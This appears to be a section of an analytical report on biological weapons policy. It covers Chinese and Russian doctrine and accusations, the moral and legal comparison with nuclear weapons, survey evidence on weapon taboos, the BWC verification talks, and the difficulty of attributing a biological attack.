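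Analysts disagree about how authoritative the textbook is. Wortzel calls it the most authoritative explanation of Chinese military strategy available, but Defense One says only that people consider it "relatively authoritative". Wortzel says its closest American equivalent is a Joint Doctrine Note, a nonbinding document that the Pentagon issues to encourage discussion. The textbook is therefore good evidence of what senior Chinese officers learn to think about, but it is not a war plan.

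The book also presents China mainly as a target. It rates terrorists and rogue actors as the greatest biological threat. It considers the United States likely to engage in biological warfare because no other country has used nuclear weapons, and says Washington has already taken steps to seize the high ground in military biology. The section ends by explaining why the PLA should seize that high ground itself. Wortzel notes that the book does not distinguish between defensive and offensive uses of new biology.

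### Official positions and accusations against American laboratories

Both governments say they uphold the BWC. China's most recent full statement is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025). It says China "always fully and rigorously" meets its obligations under the treaty, and it calls for a legally binding protocol with effective verification and a new international agency for biological arms control. The white paper repeatedly attacks "a certain country", plainly the United States, over nuclear weapons and missile defence, but its biosecurity section does not attack that country or name any foreign laboratory.

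Chinese diplomats have been less restrained elsewhere. In 2021, while China faced questions about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, a foreign ministry spokesperson asked why the United States was building so many "biolabs" around the world and what it was doing at Fort Detrick. Chinese party media also repeated Russian claims about American weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Wortzel traces part of the Chinese suspicion of the United States to 1946, when the United States gave Ishii Shirō immunity from prosecution in exchange for information about Japan's biological weapons. Chinese political education still cites the deal as proof of American intentions.

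Russia's accusations are older and more detailed. Zilinskas collected examples from 2012 to 2015. General Yevgeny Starkov, who commanded Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, said in November 2012 that Western states had spent billions on new agents that bypassed the BWC. In 2013 Gennady Onishchenko, the chief public health inspector, blamed the spread of African swine fever into Russia on an American-supported laboratory in Georgia. In 2015 Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said the number of laboratories under American control had grown twentyfold.

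Many of these laboratories exist. The United States has paid for buildings and equipment in former Soviet republics under a programme that began in the 1990s to secure weapons materials, and says that the laboratories monitor disease and belong to their host countries. American mistakes have helped the Russian case. In 2015 Russian diplomats complained that the United States had sent anthrax to 194 addresses in ten countries, and an army laboratory in Utah had in fact been shipping live samples by mistake. The shipments show carelessness but give little support to the charge of a weapons programme.

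In September 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia called a special meeting of BWC members to consider its claims. The meeting ended without agreement, and Russia then asked the United Nations Security Council to set up an investigation. China voted with Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russian officials were still making the claims in 2026.

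According to Bioethics Today's *The Danger of Conflating the Russian Scientific Community with Putin's Regime*, Putin has also alleged that others are developing "ethnic biological weapons" against Russians, and the Moscow geneticist Oleg Balanovsky publicly contradicted him. In 2017, during a dispute over the export of Russian biological samples, *The Moscow Times* reported that the accused laboratory had just won a government award for service quality. In December 2024 the FSB, Russia's security service, said that an imprisoned American, Gene Spector, had gathered information for a Pentagon "genetic screening system" for Russians. Meduza's *Ethnic weapons and immortality* (2024) pointed out that the FSB's statement did little to explain what Spector had done.

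Russian and Chinese calls for verification are somewhat at odds with both countries' records. NTI's *China Biological Overview* notes that China asked for a verification mechanism in 2000 but objected to the draft protocol a year later, saying it promoted discriminatory export controls. The United States then rejected the draft, so other governments have since been able to support verification without having to accept inspectors. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* also calls for stronger verification, and blames part of the Biological Weapons Convention's weakness on secretive American and NATO military activity.

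### Intentions, forecasts and warnings

Western analysts who see these texts as statements of intent have to explain why so many of them describe a threat from the United States. Wortzel, drawing on experience, says that when Chinese officers praise a powerful foreign military's achievements, they are implicitly asking for the same capability. He may well be right about how PLA officers argue for funding. But if both praise for a weapon and fear of it count as signs of wanting one, almost anything an officer writes about biology could serve as evidence. Wortzel himself found no open discussion of the PLA using biological weapons.

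He also sees the size of China's defensive forces as a sign of real fear. The PLA has at least 25 brigades for defence against chemical weapons, while the active US Army has two comparable brigades. However, these troops also prepare for chemical and nuclear attacks, and an army planning to use biological weapons would need protection too.

A military journal can publish an idea that its government does not intend to follow. In November 1970, a year after Nixon renounced biological weapons, the US Army's *Military Review* ran an article by Carl Larson called "Ethnic Weapons", which Zilinskas lists among his sources. The same journal published Guo's first essay 35 years later. A suspicious Soviet officer could have cited Larson's article against the United States much as American analysts now cite Zhang's book against China.

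The view that these writers are military doctors with no influence on doctrine fits Guo reasonably well, but not He Fuchu, who rose to help lead Chinese military research, or Zhang, who was never a doctor. Wortzel notes, though, that China's leader, Xi Jinping, did not promote Zhang or Du after reorganising the armed forces in 2016. Chinese military medicine is also one of the places where an offensive programme could be hidden, although Beijing says its institutes do defensive work.

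Zilinskas suggested three possible explanations for Russia's large biodefence effort and did not choose between them. Russian leaders may really believe that the United States is developing biological weapons, they may be retaliating for the State Department's annual accusations, or they may be using defensive work to hide an offensive programme. All three could be true, since the Soviet Union sincerely suspected the Americans in the 1970s while expanding its own programme. Russian and Chinese texts that accuse the United States are therefore poor evidence of a plan to attack. They are not reassuring, though, because a government that believes its rival is breaking the ban has a reason to break it too.

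## Moral and legal judgements on disease and on nuclear weapons

Russia, China and the United States accuse one another of secret biological weapons work because the charge is damaging. None of them would accuse another of having nuclear weapons, since all three own them openly. Pakistan celebrates 28 May, the anniversary of its first nuclear tests in 1998, as a national day. Cross and Carus reject the idea that biological weapons could bring a country similar prestige, because governments hide these programmes for fear that exposure would damage them politically.

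In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that biological weapons were terrible but "nuclear is even beyond", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Yet the United States destroyed its biological weapons half a century ago and keeps thousands of nuclear ones, which is odd if a weapon's reputation depends on how much harm it can do.

International law also treats biological weapons more strictly than nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, considered whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons. Some governments argued that old treaties against poison already banned them, because radiation poisons people. The court disagreed because states had understood those treaties to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or suffocate. It found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but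 it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The Biological Weapons Convention makes no exception for a state in that position. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The argument that disease is more humane

People first made this argument about gas. Gas injured about 1.3 million people in the First World War and killed more than 90,000, according to *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (McCauley and Payne, 2010). That is roughly one death for every fourteen injuries, a much lower rate than for bullets and shells. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had fought in the trenches, argued in 1925 that gas was the more humane weapon.

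In the late 1950s the US Army's Chemical Corps, the branch responsible for chemical and biological weapons, took a similar case to the public. The Corps wanted more money and a better reputation, and in 1959 its supporters began promoting new agents as a way to win wars without killing. They included Major General William Creasy, who had led the Corps until the year before, and J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had run its research and development. Rothschild expanded his case in a 1964 book, *Tomorrow's Weapons*. The campaigners often cited chemicals that confused people for a few hours, but their reasoning applied equally to diseases that most people survive. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), American researchers had begun the biological programme as a deterrent and came to value weapons that could sicken people temporarily.

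The argument is that spreading disease can do less harm than the alternatives, not that it is good. Suppose an army has to drive an enemy out of a city. It could destroy the city with a nuclear weapon, or fight through it street by street and kill thousands of residents. If it could instead make everyone too ill to fight for two weeks, most would recover and still have homes. Someone who objects to the illness but accepts the nuclear strike or the street fighting has to explain why the method matters more than the number of dead.

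The Chemical Corps had promised only that victims would recover. Guo Jiwei, the Chinese military doctor, went further and proposed weapons whose effects the attacker could reverse, so that even conquest could be "merciful". In his 2006 article, Guo acknowledged that command of biotechnology was not yet part of any country's real military power.

### Whether an attack could stay non-lethal

A disease that only incapacitates most people can still kill many of the weakest who catch it. In a hypothetical city, such a disease makes 500,000 people ill. If 400,000 of them were otherwise healthy and one in a thousand dies, that is 400 deaths. If the other 100,000 are infants, old people or already sick, and two in a hundred die, that adds 2,000. A small vulnerable group can therefore account for most of the deaths. The example also assumes that hospitals keep working, which is unlikely when the nurses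 are ill too.

Experience with chemical agents is not encouraging either. In October 2002 Russian security forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to rescue more than 800 hostages held by Chechen militants. The gas killed well over 100 of the hostages, although the Russians had chosen the time and place and had ambulances outside. An army spreading a disease through an enemy city would have much less control.

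Soldiers may also use a non-lethal weapon to make killing easier. In Vietnam, American helicopters dropped large numbers of tear gas grenades on Vietcong strongholds, and B-52 bombers followed immediately with high explosives or fragmentation bombs. McCauley and Payne conclude that the purpose was apparently to drive people, whether fighters or civilians, out of tunnels and then wound or kill them rather than capture them. The US government had defended the gas as humane, but a humane result depends on the army's restraint, which no weapon can guarantee. Defenders of the gas could reply that the bombs did the killing and that a more scrupulous army would have taken prisoners, but that reply also relies on the army's restraint.

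Even if an incapacitating attack killed fewer people than the alternatives, leaders might use such a weapon more often because it seemed mild. Suppose they would use the incapacitating disease in one crisis in ten, killing 2,400 people each time as in the example above, but would order a nuclear strike, killing 100,000, in only one crisis in a thousand. An average of 240 people would then die per crisis with the "humane" weapon available, and 100 with the nuclear one. All these figures are invented, and an advocate could dispute the frequencies. However, the Chemical Corps and Guo both recommended their weapons partly because leaders would find them easier to use, so they could not easily claim that use would stay rare.

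Guo's version has another problem. People who recover under foreign rule have still lost their country, and an attacker who can reverse an illness can also refuse to do so until the victims obey.

### The argument that disease is worse

Prohibitions on poison are much older than germ theory. In 1863 Abraham Lincoln's government issued the Lieber Code, a set of rules for the Union army. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the germy paradox* quotes the code's statement that poison is "wholly excluded from modern warfare". The same code allowed an army to starve its enemies, "armed or unarmed", to make them surrender sooner. Starvation can be as cruel as poisoning, so preventing suffering cannot have been the only reason for the ban on poison.

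At The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread poisonous gas before anyone had used them in battle. McCauley and Payne find this extraordinary, because countries usually denounce a new weapon only after suffering from it or failing to acquire it. The ban had no means of enforcement, and armies on both sides broke it during the First World War. Public disgust at the results helped produce the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which extended the prohibition to germ weapons.

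A prohibition is not right just because it is old. But a complete ban that soldiers already recognise is easier to keep than a rule that allows only some diseases as weapons, because each army would classify the diseases it used as mild.

The international relations scholar Michelle Bentley gives other reasons for the revulsion in War on the Rocks' *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2023), which summarises her book of the same name. People can run from a gunman or leave a burning building, but they cannot escape an infection inside their own body. They also cannot see it coming and may pass it to their family. Bentley adds that biological weapons are widely believed to be indiscriminate, though she concedes that anthrax can be targeted fairly narrowly, while landmines, a conventional weapon, are indiscriminate.

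Most of these objections also apply to nuclear weapons. Radiation is invisible and enters the body, and survivors of Hiroshima were still developing cancers decades later. Fallout crosses borders. Contagious disease is different because it keeps spreading after the attack, so the attacker does not decide how much harm it does. That is a strong reason to treat contagious weapons as uniquely dangerous, but it does not explain why the law is equally strict about anthrax, which is not contagious.

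The objection that best separates disease from nuclear weapons is that making biological weapons betrays medicine. Designing them takes people trained to understand and treat illness, and an army doctor who experimented on prisoners led Japan's programme. Patients have to let doctors put things into their bodies that they cannot check for themselves, and they do not depend on nuclear physicists in the same way.

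Using a health programme for a covert operation can damage trust long after the operation ends. In 2011 the CIA used a sham vaccination campaign in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad to look for Osama bin Laden. Militants later cited it when they attacked polio vaccinators, and in 2014 the White House promised that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes as cover again. The CIA was not trying to spread disease, and a government caught doing so through its health workers would give people a far better reason to refuse a vaccine.

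### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has written the best-known account of moral restraint on nuclear weapons. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nobody has used them since 1945, because the United States also chose not to use them against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam and, in 1991, Iraq. In her view, protest movements, diplomacy and officials' own revulsion gradually built a taboo against nuclear use. McCauley and Payne quote her judgement that this taboo is "essential to explaining why nuclear weapons have remained unused".

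In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in private that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They treated it as an obstacle to policy, which is good evidence that it already constrained people who did not share it. By 1991 American leaders gave little serious thought to using nuclear weapons against Iraq. But they expected to win easily without them, so the case does not show whether the taboo would restrain leaders who were losing.

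The taboo Tannenwald describes forbids using nuclear weapons but not owning them, while the prohibition on biological weapons forbids both. One explanation is that nuclear weapons are meant to deter attacks without being used. In 1983 the US Catholic bishops condemned nuclear attacks on cities but accepted deterrence under strict conditions, as a temporary arrangement that might prevent war while governments disarmed. Many people who hate nuclear weapons accept some version of this justification.

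A government with a biological arsenal could offer the same excuse only if the arsenal deterred anyone. If Koblentz is right that secrecy and uncertain effects make such an arsenal a poor deterrent, it has little purpose except use or revenge, and the moral case for tolerating it disappears. Whether biological weapons are morally worse than nuclear ones therefore depends partly on whether Koblentz or Martin is right about deterrence. Someone persuaded by Martin would have to find another reason to condemn biological weapons more severely, or condemn nuclear ones just as much.

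### What surveys have found

If a taboo means refusing to consider a weapon at all, the weapon's usefulness should not affect whether people support using it. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this for nuclear weapons in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), a survey experiment with American respondents, and found only a weak aversion. Respondents were much more willing to support a nuclear strike when it had a military advantage over a conventional one, and those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States.

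A more recent experiment, reported in *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026), compares nuclear and biological weapons directly. Americans judged hypothetical strikes in which the type of weapon, expected civilian casualties and chance of success varied at random. This lets researchers separate people's dislike of a weapon from their dislike of the deaths it would cause. According to *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the researchers' summary published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, more than 1,000 people took part, and the strikes supported Japan in a war with Russia or China.

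Respondents in this experiment cared most about expected casualties and also considered effectiveness, but they preferred some weapons to others even when all else was equal. They liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. Their preference for biological weapons over nuclear ones contrasts with the law, which is stricter about biological weapons.

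The ranking may not be very stable. For *Experimental evidence on the strength of nuclear and chemical weapon "taboos"*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) surveyed 2,350 American and British citizens. Respondents were more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, even though they correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and indiscriminate. This reverses the order of chemical and nuclear weapons found in the other experiment, but the two used different samples and scenarios. Smetana and his colleagues did not ask about biological weapons.

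Willingness to use a weapon also differs from willingness to punish someone else for using it. During the war in Ukraine, the polling company YouGov asked three groups of Americans how NATO should respond if Russia used a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon there.

| Russian weapon | Support sending NATO forces | Support shooting down Russian planes over Ukraine | Oppose shooting them down |
|---|---|---|---|
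| Nuclear | 38% | 49% | 27% |
| Biological | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Chemical | 30% | 38% | 30% |

These figures modestly support the idea that a biological attack would provoke a weaker response than a nuclear one. The gap is nine points for sending forces and six for shooting down planes. However, the poll did not hold casualties equal, and respondents probably imagined a nuclear attack killing more people. Ukraine also has no alliance treaty with the United States, so Americans might respond differently to an attack on their own troops.

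People may hide their real views on using chemical weapons, so researchers writing for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) used a list experiment. In a typical list experiment, each person in one group sees several statements and reports only how many they agree with, while a second group does the same with one sensitive statement added. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.25, about a quarter of the second group must agree with the added statement, though nobody has had to admit it. The researchers found that about 10 per cent of Americans openly supported using chemical weapons in war and another 15 per cent did so privately.

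The stigma on chemical weapons evidently made most supporters keep quiet without changing their minds. If leaders are similar, a government's public horror at biological weapons is weak evidence of what it would do in secret. But none of these surveys tested leaders, and a president choosing a weapon has advisers, allies and laws to consider.

### Bentley and Cross on what restrains states

Bentley argues that moral revulsion is a major reason states do not use biological weapons. Even governments that approved their use as an option have rarely used them. She notes that American officials meant the BWC to turn an existing taboo into law. James Leonard, who helped negotiate it, spoke of getting the taboo "on the books". When Moscow admitted to its huge programme in the early 1990s, other countries condemned it, and the United States did not restart its own.

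She thinks COVID-19 has strengthened the taboo by showing everyone what a biological attack might look like. As evidence she cites American strategies published in 2022 and a British one from 2023, which emphasise international norms against biological weapons.

Glenn Cross rejects the taboo as an explanation, both in his own work and in his work with Carus. Cross and Carus name Bentley's book as the best statement of the view they oppose. They argue instead that states find biological weapons of little use, and that governments can gain diplomatic credit by outlawing something they do not want. If the taboo were what restrained states, they argue, programmes should have multiplied as challenges to the norm grew in recent years, but they see no such increase.

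Much of Bentley's evidence fits either theory. The United States had no reason to restart a programme it considered useless, whatever its officials felt about disease. Governments can praise norms in strategy documents without giving anything up. The pandemic made disease look more frightening, which might increase disgust or might interest someone looking for a frightening weapon. Bentley acknowledges that some sceptics fear the second possibility.

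Cross and Carus have better evidence in cases where morality seems an unlikely restraint. They cite research showing that Hitler explicitly forbade work on offensive biological weapons, and that the SS pursued them anyway. Hitler's reasons did not include reluctance to kill civilians. Governments have also been willing to use toxins for assassinations, where small quantities and deniability are advantages, as one would expect if usefulness mattered more than the taboo.

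Yet Cross and Carus also say that the near-universal desire to hide these programmes suggests that norms and agreements influence how governments see them. Shame did not stop Rhodesia's biological attacks on guerrillas, but the political leaders who knew about them went to great lengths to avoid responsibility. Cross and Carus also list the political damage from breaking a norm among the things a government weighs before starting a programme.

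The American decision of 1969 does not fit the strict definition of a taboo, which rules out a weapon without any weighing of advantages and disadvantages. Nixon's advisers weighed these at length and counted the illegality of first use as a disadvantage. The norm therefore had some influence on the decision, though less than Bentley claims and more than Cross and Carus need for their argument.

The two sides would make different predictions only if biological weapons became clearly useful. At present, a government that expects to gain almost nothing from them will give them up whether the political damage from having them is large or small, so non-use is not evidence of how large that damage is.

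### Why a taboo on use might be dangerous

Phillip McCauley, a biochemist, and Rodger Payne, a political scientist, focused more on what happens when governments rely on the taboo than on whether it works. They started from the argument of Cold War strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin that arms control should make war less likely, above all by limiting weapons that tempt an enemy to strike first. Schelling and Halperin recommended limiting capabilities because nobody can be sure of another government's intentions.

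McCauley and Payne argue that biological arms control has gone backwards. Members of the BWC have strengthened the ban on use, partly by withdrawing the reservations that let them retaliate in kind under the Geneva Protocol, but they cannot verify what others are able to make. A state with advanced laboratories keeps a capability that looks threatening from outside, and its neighbours must guess what it intends. Those neighbours will be less willing to live with that uncertainty because everyone considers the weapon abhorrent. They also cannot count on deterrence if an attack might be hard to trace, and some will be tempted to attack the suspected state first.

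In their account, the nuclear taboo avoids part of this problem because deterrence reinforces the taboo. A government worried about a rival's nuclear weapons can threaten to retaliate, and both governments know that the attacker would be identified. With biological weapons, restraint depends more on the taboo.

McCauley and Payne's main example is the policy the United States adopted after the attacks of September 2001. President George W. Bush announced that he would act against hostile states before they could use weapons of mass destruction or give them to terrorists, and he invaded Iraq partly on those grounds. McCauley and Payne note that the United States judged states as much by the kind of government they had as by their weapons research. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, admitted that the United States had privately approached several countries that had covert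 biological programmes but that it did not name in public.

Suspicions at the time also went far beyond what anyone could prove. McCauley and Payne cite a research centre's estimate that 14 states had active programmes, among them Cuba, India, Libya and Taiwan. In its report for 2024, the State Department judged that only Russia and North Korea had them. Some of the other states may have ended their programmes, but a policy of attacking suspects would have had many doubtful targets.

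The argument is more convincing about the danger of suspicion than about the taboo's part in it. Americans would have feared anthrax in Iraqi hands in 2003 even if nobody had considered it immoral. Inspections did not prevent that war either, although UN inspectors with broad powers were working in Iraq until days before the invasion. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, although international inspectors had been visiting the country for years. Verification is less likely to reassure a government that has already decided its opponent will cheat.

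McCauley and Payne want to keep the taboo and add inspections by people who know how laboratories and drug factories work. The inspectors would have enough time on site to compare blueprints with buildings and talk to staff. McCauley and Payne admit the inspections might cost billions of dollars but expect a preventive war or a biological attack to cost far more.

### The talks on verification

Governments have been trying to add such a system to the BWC since 1991, when members asked experts to study it. Negotiators worked on a protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheats but would expose drug companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said the United States alone had "tens of thousands" of facilities that might be relevant.

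The deeper difficulty is that the treaty bans purposes, so even good inspections would more often produce grounds for suspicion or reassurance than proof.

Talks on verification stalled for two decades. In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

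The American position then seemed to change. On 23 September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged BWC members to worry less about the proposal's details and use the unexpected political opening.

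The United States gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on an arms control blog, points out that the White House published no plan and that the United States submitted no working paper to the talks that December. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building returns, flag worrying research and detect outbreaks early. He mentioned verification only at the end and didn't explain what AI would contribute to it.

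Software that compared thousands of declarations, publications and purchases might detect an inconsistency that a small staff would miss. But it would have little data on a laboratory that a government kept secret, and the purpose of the work it did detect would be as hard to judge as it is for a human inspector. A country accused on the basis of an American system's findings would also want to know how the system had reached them.

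At the working group's session in February 2026, delegates agreed that the treaty's 2027 review conference should create a further group on compliance and verification. They disagreed about what it should discuss, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily report from the talks. The United States wanted to limit verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

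In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Delegates settled nearly all of that passage by the end of the week, after the Dutch facilitator borrowed language from Article I. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the whole draft. That figure overstates how close they were to success, because agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the remaining disputes included some of the oldest. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls, where countries that want easier access to biotechnology oppose those that insist on their right to refuse a sale.

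Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process risked "imploding" without a deal. A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the Geneva Protocol.

The working group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Even full agreement would only create a group to discuss how verification might work. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has suggested finding ways for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect at once, because the next one is not due until 2032.

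## How a biological attack would be traced and whether nuclear weapons would answer it

Because the BWC has no inspectors, a government that suspected a biological attack would have to do most of the investigating itself while treating the sick. Before it could punish anyone, it would have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate and who caused it, a process called attribution. Several nuclear powers have said or hinted that they might answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. How well such a threat deters depends on whether they could identify the attacker and whether anyone believes they would carry it out.

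### The questions investigators have to answer

Investigators must determine whether an outbreak is unusual, whether somebody caused it on purpose, who did it, and whether they can show this to others. Doctors and public health officials are usually the first to notice something odd, such as a disease appearing far from where it normally occurs. Laboratories can identify the organism and compare it with known samples, but they cannot tell from it what anyone intended. Police and intelligence agencies do most of the work of establishing intent and finding a culprit. Diplomats then need evidence they can publish to convince other countries, but governments are reluctant to publish intelligence that would expose an informant.

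To trace a biological attack, investigators need early samples, a clear record of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference material for comparison, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of American biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). Collecting this material can conflict with saving lives. Police want to preserve samples as evidence, while health officials want to share them widely so that others can develop treatments.

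International bodies could help only a little. Under Article VI of the BWC, a member can complain to the UN Security Council, but each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, and all five have nuclear weapons. The UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate an alleged attack without the Council's permission, under a mechanism dating from 1987, but no Secretary-General has used it for a biological case. The team could examine patients and samples in the victim's country, but it would have no right to enter the suspect's laboratories.

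### How long three investigations took

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the city had a military biological institute, and in March 1980 the United States publicly raised its suspicions. Some prominent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, including Matthew Meselson, who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons. In May 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city, and in 1994 they published evidence that most of the victims had been downwind of the institute on the same day.

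American officials therefore suspected the right culprit within a year, but it took almost fifteen years to produce evidence that persuaded most sceptics. The delay helped the Soviet Union. Pilch and Pomper say the Soviets closed the Sverdlovsk production plant after the accident and continued the work in Kazakhstan.

The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. When doctors diagnosed the first victim in early October, the US health secretary suggested that he might have caught the disease by drinking from a stream. Within two weeks, investigators had found letters containing anthrax and knew the outbreak was deliberate, but finding the sender took much longer. Some early news reports wrongly linked the powder to Iraq, and the FBI spent years investigating an innocent scientist, whom the government later paid millions of dollars in a settlement. In August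 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's own biodefence institute. He had killed himself days earlier, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual cases of pneumonia in December 2019, and seven years later governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. American intelligence agencies judged in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they were divided over whether it had spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Germany's foreign intelligence service had reportedly put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 per cent in 2020. The World Health Organization's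 expert group reported in 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards a natural origin, but that China had not supplied the information needed to settle the question.

| Case | Noticing something unusual | Deciding whether it was deliberate | Naming a culprit | Persuading outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Days locally, months abroad | About 13 years to confirm an accident | Less than a year for American suspicions, 13 years for a Russian admission | About 15 years |
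| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Days | Less than two weeks | Almost seven years | Some experts still doubt the case |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Weeks | Under two years for US agencies to judge that it was not a weapon | No agreed answer | No agreed answer |

None of these cases was an attack by one state on another, so they are only a rough guide to how long it would take to trace one. A victim at war would suspect its enemy much sooner, and it would control its own patients and samples, as the FBI did in 2001. But the suspected state would control its own laboratories and records, as the Soviet Union did, and if it had just carried out an attack, it would have even more reason than the Soviets did to keep investigators away.

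### Attempts to speed up attribution

The Biden administration's 2022 biodefence strategy set a target of assessing a biological threat within a week of obtaining a suitable sample. Meeting that target would help doctors and narrow the possible explanations, but in the 2001 letter attacks the FBI knew almost immediately that it was dealing with anthrax and still needed years to name a suspect.

Software may help trace outbreaks caused by engineered organisms, because it can learn to recognise how particular laboratories modify DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a 2020 competition in which one system picked the correct laboratory for 81.9 per cent of the engineered sequences it examined. However, it was choosing among laboratories whose work was already in its data, and a secret weapons programme's work would not be. Even a correct match would not necessarily identify the attacker.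 The FBI traced the 2001 anthrax to a flask in Ivins's care, but more than a hundred people had access to its contents.

The Pentagon has recently taken more interest in the problem. On 12 March 2026 Robert Kadlec, the official responsible for both nuclear deterrence and biological defence, spoke at the launch of a report on deterring biological weapons. The National Defense University and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency hosted the event (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say Pentagon policy treats attribution as a key part of both deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment.

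Specialists disagree about how close the United States is to a working system. The Center for Global Security Research (2026) said in a workshop summary that the technologies for a strong deterrence and defence posture were "now largely available", though nobody had yet combined them. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the United States has no nationwide system that can quickly compare genetic data with medical, police and intelligence records, and that it has lost foreign sources of information by leaving the World Health Organization and withdrawing health staff from other countries. Their criticism carries more weight for attribution, because investigators would depend on samples and records from places where American officials no longer work.

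Biberman is more pessimistic, arguing in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that an attack with a genetically engineered weapon might be impossible to attribute, so the threat of retaliation would fail and only much stronger international controls would remain. Her argument is most plausible for an attacker that only wants to do harm. A state that wanted territory or concessions would usually have to reveal that it wanted them, which would give investigators a place to start.

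### How sure a leader would need to be

Suppose officials initially put the chance that an outbreak is an attack at 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. They then find evidence that is 20 times as likely to turn up after an attack as in a natural outbreak. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent. Even with this evidence, a natural outbreak is still about five times as likely as an attack.

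A second, independent finding of equal strength raises the odds to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80 per cent. This holds only if the findings are independent. If two intelligence reports came from the same informant, the second might, given the first, be only twice as likely after an attack as without one. The probability would then reach only 29 per cent.

Just as the same evidence looks different in peacetime and in a crisis, it looks different to governments that start with different suspicions.

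| Government | Initial probability of an attack | After one finding | After two findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral country that doubts the accusation | 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| The victim in the example | 1% | 17% | 80% |
| An ally that already expected an attack | 20% | 83% | 99% |

It is hard to show others who was responsible for a biological attack, partly because a neutral country could accept every fact the victim presented and still reasonably think the outbreak was natural.

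The 80 per cent is also only the probability that somebody attacked. If the victim is 70 per cent sure that any attack came from a particular rival, the chance that the rival is guilty is 0.8 times 0.7, or 56 per cent. A leader who retaliated would have a 44 per cent chance of hitting a country that had not carried out the attack.

How sure a leader should be of a country's guilt before retaliating depends on the benefit of punishing a guilty country (B) and the harm of punishing an innocent one (C). Retaliation makes sense only if the probability of guilt is above C/(B + C). That threshold is 50 per cent if the harm equals the benefit, 80 per cent if the harm is four times the benefit, and 99 per cent if it is 99 times the benefit.

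On any reasonable estimate of B and C, an 80 per cent probability that the suspected country was responsible would be far too low for a nuclear response, though it might be enough for sanctions. A nuclear strike on an innocent country could kill hundreds of thousands of people and start a nuclear war. Leaders have used force on much weaker evidence, but with less at stake. President Barack Obama later said that when he ordered the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the odds that bin Laden was in the compound were only 55 to 45. A mistake would have harmed one household and American relations with Pakistan.

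### The 1991 warning to Iraq

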